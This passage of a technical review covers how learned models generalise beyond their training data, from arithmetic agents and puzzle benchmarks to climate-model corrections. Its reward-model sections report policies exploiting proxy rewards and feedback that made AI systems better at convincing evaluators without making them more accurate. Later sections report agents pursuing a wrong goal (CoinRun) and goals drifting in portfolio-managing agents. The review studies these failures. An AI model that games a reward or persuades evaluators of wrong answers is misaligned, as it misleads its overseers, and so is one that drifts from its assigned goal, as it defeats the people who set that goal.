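where A(x) is a learned matrix, and uses two more learned matrices to choose the symbol and the move. It has no position numbers, so it can't encounter an unfamiliar one. It trained on 225 decimal sums with at most three digits per number, and the team found no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,450 digits. The best binary version trained on 20 sums and made no errors on numbers of up to 3,850 digits. Multiplication also worked, though only up to 180 decimal digits after training on five. The team stopped at these lengths because longer calculations did not fit in memory.

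An addition of 2,450 digits takes this agent about 12 million steps. If it made one error per million steps, it would finish such a sum correctly only about six times in a million, so its success is strong evidence that it learned the procedure almost exactly. But the design helped a lot. The agent's memory had as many entries as the original program had states. The agent also sees only one cell at a time, so a long sum takes more steps but mostly presents situations it has already encountered in short ones.

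The choice of test numbers matters as much as their length. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, could add random binary numbers of 2,000 digits after training on 20, but later researchers found that it failed on short, highly regular numbers. Random sums rarely require a carry to pass through many columns. In decimal addition, an incoming carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that loses a carry after five such columns in a row would still get more than 99% of random 2,000-digit sums right.

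For this reason, Papazov and colleagues also tested every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. These pairs still miss the longest carries, because either every column starts a new carry, as in 555 + 555, or none does, as in 444 + 555. A better test would be 999…9 + 1, where a single carry has to pass through the whole number. The agent would probably succeed, because any long sum requires it to move information across thousands of cells, but a tester can check this directly.

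### Small models trained to write out their steps

Language models often write intermediate steps before their answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. To test how well this reasoning extends beyond what a model was trained on, some researchers have trained small models from scratch on artificial data. In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained such models to transform strings of letters using two operations, replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and rotating the string. The models were almost always right on familiar combinations and string lengths but usually failed on new ones, even though the steps they wrote often looked sensible.

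Shorter problems can also be outside the training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small GPT on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training example gave a randomly scrambled board followed by a solving program's moves. The model solved all but two of 3,000 new boards, almost always with the same moves as the program. But it failed on a board one move from the solution and on an already solved board, where it only had to output the end marker. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

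Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no puzzles that started that close. But every training example passes through a board one move from the solution. The model therefore handled that position correctly at the end of a long solution but incorrectly when the puzzle started there. By the standard of the Othello and orbit tests, it gave different answers for the same state. Training on some examples that start partway through a solution would show whether this is easy to fix.

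A model can sometimes produce a long solution if it consists of familiar pieces. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* describes Sudoku experiments in which a transformer periodically summarised its work and continued from the summary. The total length of its reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and testing, but each segment stayed about as long as in training. The paper treats generalising in this way as a much easier problem than ordinary length generalisation.

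### Apple's four puzzles

Outsiders don't know exactly what large language models were trained on, so a tester can't be sure that a problem is longer than any training example. Researchers at Apple addressed this by using puzzles of adjustable size. Larger puzzles follow the same rules and are probably rarer in the training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested five reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings.

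In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the N − 1 disks back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^N − 1.

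The other puzzles were checker jumping, river crossing and blocks world. In checker jumping, two rows of checkers swap sides along a line. In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In blocks world, blocks have to form a particular stack. For each puzzle, a simulator carried out the model's moves one by one and rejected any answer with an illegal move or a wrong final position. The team collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size.

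| Puzzle | Moves needed | Size at which accuracy was close to zero | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 for N disks | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 for N of each colour | About 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River crossing | 11 for 3 pairs | Mostly 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks world | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | About 30 blocks | At least 45 |

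The exact size depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks and failed with 9. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well within their length limits. Standard versions of the same models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on the largest.

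Length alone doesn't explain the differences between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong at around the fourth move of an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

### Supplying the algorithm

The Apple team also tested the models with an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, and the team concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a strategy.

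The choice of algorithms weakens this conclusion. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models received the standard recursive method, which they probably knew already. For checker jumping, they received a backtracking search, which tries every legal move and goes back after reaching a dead end, so they still had to work out which moves to make. With four checkers of each colour there are 630 ways to arrange the board, and writing out a search through even some of them is much harder than listing the 24 moves of the solution.

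Checker jumping has a direct recipe that would make a better test. Each colour has at most one legal move at any point, so the recipe is just the order in which the colours move. With four checkers of each colour, red makes 1 move, blue 2, red 3, blue 4, red 4, blue 4, red 3, blue 2 and red 1. A model that still failed when given this recipe would clearly be having trouble executing the steps.

### Small errors over many moves

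A model that has learned the right rule can still make a mistake when it has to apply the rule hundreds of times. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability of a perfect solution with L moves is p^L. At 99.9% accuracy per move, this probability is 0.77 for 255 moves and 0.36 for 1,023. The last column of the table uses the accuracy per move that would give DeepSeek-R1's 18% success rate with 8 disks.

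| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate per move, it roughly squares the probability of solving the puzzle. Even a small error rate can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 18% to about zero fits this formula, since squaring 18% gives about 3%, and a model with a 3% success rate would often fail all 25 attempts.

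A constant error rate per move does not fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the Tower of Hanoi. It solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time. If its success rate was 95%, a constant error rate would produce a mistake in the first 50 moves of a larger puzzle only about 8% of the time. But with 8 disks, its first mistake typically came between moves 40 and 50. With 12 disks it came before move 50, although with 10 disks the model often got past 100 moves. Its error rate must therefore have depended on the size of the puzzle, which suggests that it wasn't applying one rule in the same way each time.

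Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out the random choice of tokens as a source of error. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, and its accuracy collapsed at the same puzzle sizes or earlier. This shows that random choice isn't the main cause of the collapse, but a model can still make mistakes without it. Since a model at temperature zero gives essentially the same answer every time, a single mistake in that answer lowers its score for that size from 100% to zero.

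### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Lawsen said that the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and later explained in a blog post that the comment had started as a joke. The comment is therefore a poor authority for either side, but anyone can check its three main objections.

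The first is that models ran out of tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens, so their limit of 64,000 tokens allowed 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13. This can't explain failures with 8 or 9 disks. An early version of the comment put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where accuracy actually collapsed, because it assumed that models had to repeat the whole list after every move. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that models choose to stop early. One model did write that it was stopping to keep its answer short. But a list that merely stops early contains no illegal moves, and the simulators found wrong moves well before the end. The Apple team has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

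The objection to river crossing is correct. The original experiments included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. At most three pairs can cross with a boat for two, and at most five with a boat for three, while any number can cross with a boat for four. A model that correctly recognised an impossible puzzle would have scored zero. A short program could have found the error almost instantly by searching every arrangement, since six pairs and a boat can be on the two banks in at most 2^13 = 8,192 ways. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Most models had already failed with three pairs, so the impossible puzzles did not cause the collapse, but they made it look more complete.

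Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. The models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not whether they could carry it out, because the same short program works for any number of disks and is widely available online. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, not their use of tools. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who only needs the moves could run the program.

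### Solving the puzzle in stages

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether shorter answers would help Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi. The model gave only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached, in ten trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks. It still failed consistently at around 8 disks, which suggests that long answers were not the main problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only 4 disks, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

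These results are good evidence against output limits as the main cause. They don't rule out an accumulation of small errors, since the model still had to get every move right. Working in stages may also make the puzzle harder, because the standard method is for moving a complete stack, and a solver that starts from the middle has to work out which part of the method comes next.

The same team repeated the river crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with a two-person boat. The Apple team's models had mostly failed with that boat at three pairs, so the failure was not common to all reasoning models. Gemini also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

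The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the rule about other people's agents never matters. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and plan ahead. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty here, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also conclude.

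Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) ruled out more of the possible explanations for failure in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They gave the standard versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk at a time and then showed the new position. The tool blocked illegal moves, and the model could undo a bad legal move by moving the disk back, so a single error no longer ruined the solution and the formula p^L doesn't apply. Yet both models failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, and with 8 disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a sequence of moves they had already tried from the same position.

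This is the clearest evidence that the failures had a cause other than output limits or accumulated slips. The explanation that fits Bhatia's model is plausible here too. Published solutions usually begin with a full stack, so the models may have learned to continue a familiar list of moves without learning what to do from an arbitrary position. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once and did not give the tool to reasoning models.

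### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine kinds of puzzle and six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. The puzzles ranged in difficulty from level 1, a simple check that the model understood the rules and answer format, to level 6. A program checked every answer.

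GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro Preview over 70%. The models' strengths varied a lot by puzzle:

- In Boolean satisfiability, where the solver has to make a set of logical conditions true at once, GPT-5 Pro succeeded at every level up to 6, while most of the others failed from level 3.
- In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4.
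- DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one to solve a level 6 Rubik's Cube.
- In Sudoku, almost every model failed at every level, and the only successes were at level 1, by GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking.

The Sudoku results are hard to interpret because level 1 is the control case. If most models fail it, the cause may be the required format, a single string of 81 characters, and we can't learn much from the harder levels. Utsho and colleagues also count an answer as a "collapse" if it is incomplete or their program can't read it, which mixes failures of reasoning with failures of format and length. The rules of checker jumping allow a jump only over the opposite colour, but their published checking code accepts a jump over either colour. This error makes the test too easy, so it can't explain the failures.

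A deeper problem is that the paper's main argument conflicts with its own formula, p^L, which predicts an abrupt fall in the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the right algorithm and occasionally slips. Utsho and colleagues propose that a model using a real algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, so they conclude from the abrupt failures they observe that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. To separate the two explanations, a tester needs the error rate per move at each puzzle size. Slips are enough to explain the collapse if that rate stays constant, but not if it rises, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

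All six models date from 2025, and AI companies have since released stronger ones, so current models may not fail at the same sizes.

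## Learned rewards and learned goals checked against a known objective

A program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but no program can check whether a summary is clear or a story is good. To train language models on such tasks, developers collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. In the usual version, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

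1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a lead of one point means 73%. Finally, the developers use these scores to train another model, called the policy, which writes the answers.

Training the policy against the reward model takes the reward model outside its training data. The reward model learned from comparisons of answers that an early version of the policy wrote, and training then shifts the policy towards whatever scores highest. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy will produce more of it. A held-out test on the original comparisons can't reveal this error, because it contains few such answers.

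### A large reward model in place of human judges

Collecting enough human judgements to measure this effect is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model as the true objective, much as the orbit experimenters chose the law of gravity. They used this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the policy's proxy and gold scores.

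The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called reward-model over-optimisation.

To measure how far the policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of its answers haven't changed and grows as they do. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

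R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted separately for each method. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score reaches its maximum of 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10, where the policy is no better than when it started. These numbers are only an illustration, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach that peak. A worse proxy with b = 0.25 would peak at d = 2, after about 150 answers, with a gold score of only 1.

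Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 (d = 2.4), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (d = 3.2). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing.

### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero with the same variance. Then an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The expected gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it still rises. For it to fall, the noise must have a different form or the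 relation between the two scores must change as the answers change.

Gao and colleagues think the second explanation is the main one. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy could learn to reward length, and the policy would then write answers far longer than anyone wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements as the reference. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length isn't the whole problem.

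### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model differs from human judgement in that it gives the same answer every time, whereas people disagree and make mistakes. It is also a language model built much like the proxies, so it may share errors with them that a person would notice. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident answers, for instance, the gold score will keep rising as the policy becomes overconfident. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, but not how far those labels depart from what people want.

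That second gap also exists with human labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate.

### Amount of data and distance from the starting policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers is expected to beat the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't help a policy find anything better than the best of those. A limit K on the KL divergence imposes a similar ceiling, √(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of log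 M or K, whichever is smaller, so developers should let the policy move further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to log M.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't show which is right, though the square root fitted the larger proxies better. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

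However, every question in the experiment came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of questions. Aouad and colleagues also selected among answers that a fixed model had already written. They haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In Gao's experiments, this had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings. Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains, a conclusion based on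 a calculation in Gao's paper rather than an experiment. If the policy covers distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and a and b stay constant, the final gold score rises by b d log k compared with a single round, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

### Reward models with equal held-out scores

Reward models that do equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two designs. An explicit reward model learns to output a judgement of an answer, while an implicit one scores the answer using the probabilities a language model assigns to it. The table shows how often each picked the better answer after training on mathematics problems. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

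| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Same subject, different wording | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Different subject | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The first row gives no indication that a change of wording would reduce one model to guessing. Neither design transferred to a different subject.

Other tests found smaller losses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when the testers replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the questions. The random-word test is slightly doubtful, since the replacements could change which answer is better. *SoliReward* (2025) describes a reward model for generated video that did not lose accuracy on data from elsewhere. When judging physical realism and distortion, it was right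 78.5% of the time on held-out data and 80.1% of the time on the outside data. The second dataset may have been easier, and neither figure measures what happens once a video generator trains against the scores.

### Accurate judges that train worse writers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether a judge that does better on fixed data also trains a better policy. The task was writing short stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from Reddit votes and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. They used its labels to train two kinds of smaller judge. One wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better story, and the other gave only a verdict. A policy then repeatedly wrote pairs of stories and trained on the judge's choices.

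At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak on the gold model's Elo scale, a rating computed from wins and losses. In five of the eight, the difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. More training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version produced a worse policy.

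Held-out accuracy was a poor guide here if we trust the gold model, but there are good reasons not to trust it fully. Like the more successful judges, it gives verdicts without reasoning and comes from the same family of models, so it may share preferences with them that have little to do with good writing. In one of the eight comparisons, the gold model highly rated the verdict-only judge's best policy even though 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line, which a human reader would probably object to.

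Raychev and colleagues also asked a different, much larger model to compare stories from two of the matched pairs. On the usual Elo scale, the gold ratings predict that the verdict-only policies would win about 69% and 82% of the time. They won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). The team calls this check inconclusive because it is small and the second judge used different criteria. Still, the results suggest that much of the advantage is specific to how the gold model scores stories. Testers who use a learned model as the reference should also score the final policies with at least one unrelated judge, preferably human.

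### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the developers' stated goal is a poor substitute for what they want.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in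 every training level, so the training rewards could not show which goal the agents had learned.

Langosco and colleagues give the rates only as a graph, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report figures from a replication in *CoinRun*. Their agent, trained in the same way, got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that just moves and jumps to the right at random got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and other obstacles.

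When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went past it far less often, and larger shares reduced this further. Another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco's team had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region in the upper right corner before the agent stopped using location as a guide.

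### Wrong goal or missing skill

A low score when the coin is moved could also mean that the agent can't cope with unfamiliar levels. The tester knows the true objective and can name a likely substitute, and so can score the agent on both. The control case is the usual level, with the coin at the end.

| Agent | Coin in its usual place | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the coin | Gets it | Gets it |
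| Goes right | Gets it | Passes it and reaches the end |
| Lacks the skill | Dies or gets stuck | Dies or gets stuck |

The CoinRun agents matched the middle row. They still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so their skills had carried over to the new levels. However, an agent that never had to turn back during training might pursue the coin but not know how to go left.

The same method can distinguish between two wrong goals. Every training level ends at a wall, so the agent could have learned either to go to the wall or to go right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The training method also uses a critic, a second output that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest next to the wall and hardly changed when the coin was present. The agent's actions and its critic therefore reflected different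 substitutes for the same goal.

Not every test of this kind has a right answer. The team also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape. The training reward is consistent with either, so the tester has to decide which one counts as correct before running the test.

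### Remedies for the wrong goal

Putting the coin in new places works if the designer already knows that position is the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) investigates a method that relies less on this knowledge. The method favours training levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's. An agent that goes to the usual place does badly when the reward is elsewhere, so the method should favour such levels even when they are rare. To check that low scores came from the wrong goal, the researchers also scored the agents on the substitute goal, using a score that played no part in training. The agents could still pursue that goal.

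Armstrong and colleagues instead let their agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward. Their algorithm produced two possible reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", and a person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels. A version that pursued the average of both functions, without a human choosing, got it in 65.4%.

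This is an improvement over 59.1%, but the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem goes too far because the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. That agent also received the one piece of information the original training lacked. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers' company ran the tests, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

### Goals in language-model agents

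Language models can show the same ambiguity without any reinforcement learning. DeepMind (2022) gave its model Gopher ten worked examples of sums such as x + y − 3, in which the solver first asks for the values of the unknowns. Every example had two unknowns, so the examples fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering". Gopher still asked a question when given a sum with no unknowns, which fits only the second rule.

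Such tests are harder to build for agents that carry out long tasks, because nobody outside the developer knows which goals their training data left ambiguous. One alternative is to state a goal in the instructions and see whether the agent keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. This is a slightly different failure, because an agent can start with the right goal and lose it later.

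Another version of the paper, *Technical Report* (2025), describes simulations in which agents manage share portfolios with competing goals, such as maximising profit and minimising emissions. In some runs, the researchers switched the agent's goal. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify each agent's final statement of its goal, using categories that included the assigned goal, the competing goal and a mixture of both. When switching was the only pressure, agents whose stated goal had drifted almost always described a mixture, and only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal alone. A mixture is easy to miss because the agent still mentions the assigned goal. The agent's purchases are better evidence than its statements, since a portfolio's profit and emissions can be calculated exactly.

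Process reward models score each step of a task instead of only the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. In CoinRun, for example, such a model could score every jump as a good move even as the agent went past the coin.

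## A climate model that switches off its learned correction

In every test so far, the tester already had the right answer. People using a learned component don't have it, or they wouldn't need the component, so any warning that an output is wrong has to come from the input, the model's internal calculations or the output itself. The user can then discard the suspect output and use a conventional method instead.

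Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tried this in a climate model. Their model divides the atmosphere into 13,824 columns about 200 km wide, which is too coarse to represent thunderstorms. A model with a 3 km grid does better but takes too much computing to run for many years. The team therefore trained a neural network to push the coarse model towards the fine one. To get training data, they ran the coarse model for a year while continually pulling each column towards the fine model's values. The pull was

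(fine value − coarse value) / 3 hours,

so a column that was 0.6 °C too cold warmed by an extra 0.2 °C per hour. The network learned to predict this pull from the state and location of the column, since in normal use there is no fine model to compare with.

In the finished model, each column changes at the rate

physics + η × learned correction,

where η is 1 if a novelty detector, a separate program, classes the column as familiar and 0 if it doesn't. An unfamiliar column gets only the ordinary physics. The switch matters because each correction changes the atmosphere that the network receives at the next step. A bad correction can therefore push the simulation further from the training data, where the network is likely to make worse ones.

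### The upside-down wind correction

In the 2022 experiments, a version that corrected temperature, humidity and wind crashed after 38 simulated days. With the best detector, it ran for the whole year and had smaller errors than the uncorrected model on all three measures. The detector switched off the correction in 51% of the columns.

The team later found that they had been applying the wind corrections upside down, so that the correction for the lowest of the 79 levels went to the highest. Once they fixed this, the wind corrections no longer made the model unstable. The detector had been protecting the simulation partly from a coding error. A detector that rejects half of all columns is a reason to look for a bug, and a simple known-answer test would have found this one directly. The test would supply a correction that is nonzero only at the lowest level and check which level changes.

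In 2023 the team published new results with the error fixed and with corrections that faded to zero near the top of the atmosphere. The table gives the root-mean-square error of year-long averages relative to the fine model. Each row with a correction shows the average over four networks trained from different random starting weights.

| Version | Correction switched off | Temperature at 200 hPa (K) | Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | Rain and snow (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
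|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned correction | – | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Correction always on | 0% | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Range check | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| Distance check, temperature only | 5.0% | 2.84 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Distance check, temperature and humidity | 20.6% | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

The detector in the last row helped most with water vapour and with temperature high in the atmosphere, where the always-on correction had done worse than no correction. It made almost no difference to temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. It also made the results less sensitive to random variation in training. Among the four networks, the standard deviation of the error at 200 hPa fell from 0.49 to 0.05 K. The detector roughly doubled the computing time for each step.

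These runs don't show that the detector picked out the columns with bad corrections. Nobody knows the right correction for a column that the fine model never produced, so the team could only judge the whole simulation. Some of the improvement might come from correcting less often. A run that switched off the correction in a random 21% of columns would show whether it does.

### Ways to detect an unreliable output

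The simplest detector is a range check, which rejects an input if any variable lies outside its training range. Suppose the training columns have surface temperatures from 0 to 30 °C and contain 1 to 20 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air. The check would accept a column with 18 grams at 2 °C, although air at that temperature can hold only about 4 grams. This weakness probably explains why the range check in the table rejected so few columns.

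Another approach is to measure the distance to the training data. Sanford's better detector, a one-class support vector machine, compares a column x with about 16,000 selected training columns xᵢ and computes

score = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Each term is close to its weight αᵢ if x is near the corresponding training column and close to 0 if x is far from it. The detector rejects x if the sum of the terms is below a cutoff. A larger γ makes the terms fall off faster with distance, so the detector accepts only columns close to the training data.

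The Mahalanobis distance needs only the average μ of the training data and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables go together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two variables with correlation r, measured as a and b standard deviations from their averages, d² becomes (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²). Suppose temperature and humidity have a correlation of 0.9. A column 2 standard deviations warmer and moister than average has d = 2.1, while one equally warm but 2 standard deviations drier than average has d = 8.9. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second combination hardly ever occurs.

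An ensemble uses disagreement between several trained models as the warning. This warning fails when the models are all wrong in a similar way, as Haq's ten networks were on a quadratic. For example, if five networks trained on x² between −1 and 1 predict 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 at x = 2, their standard deviation is only 0.07, but the right answer is 4.

Checking the output against a known equation avoids this problem. The heated rod again satisfies −u″ = f, with the source f = 25π² sin(5πx). If a learned solver returns 0.8 sin(5πx), substituting it into the left side gives 20π² sin(5πx), which falls short of the source by 5π² sin(5πx). This shortfall is called the residual. For a wave of this shape, the error is the residual divided by 25π², or 0.2 sin(5πx), and adding it to the output gives the exact solution. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of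 Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, prove a general version of this relation for equations of the same type on closed surfaces.

A larger residual can still accompany a smaller error. If the solver's only mistake is a fine ripple, 0.01 sin(50πx), the residual is five times as large as before, but the error is only a twentieth as large. For nonlinear equations, simple division usually can't convert one into the other.

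A conservation law provides a weaker check of the same kind. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network to replace a climate model's formulas for storm clouds. Part of the training penalised it for violating the rule that

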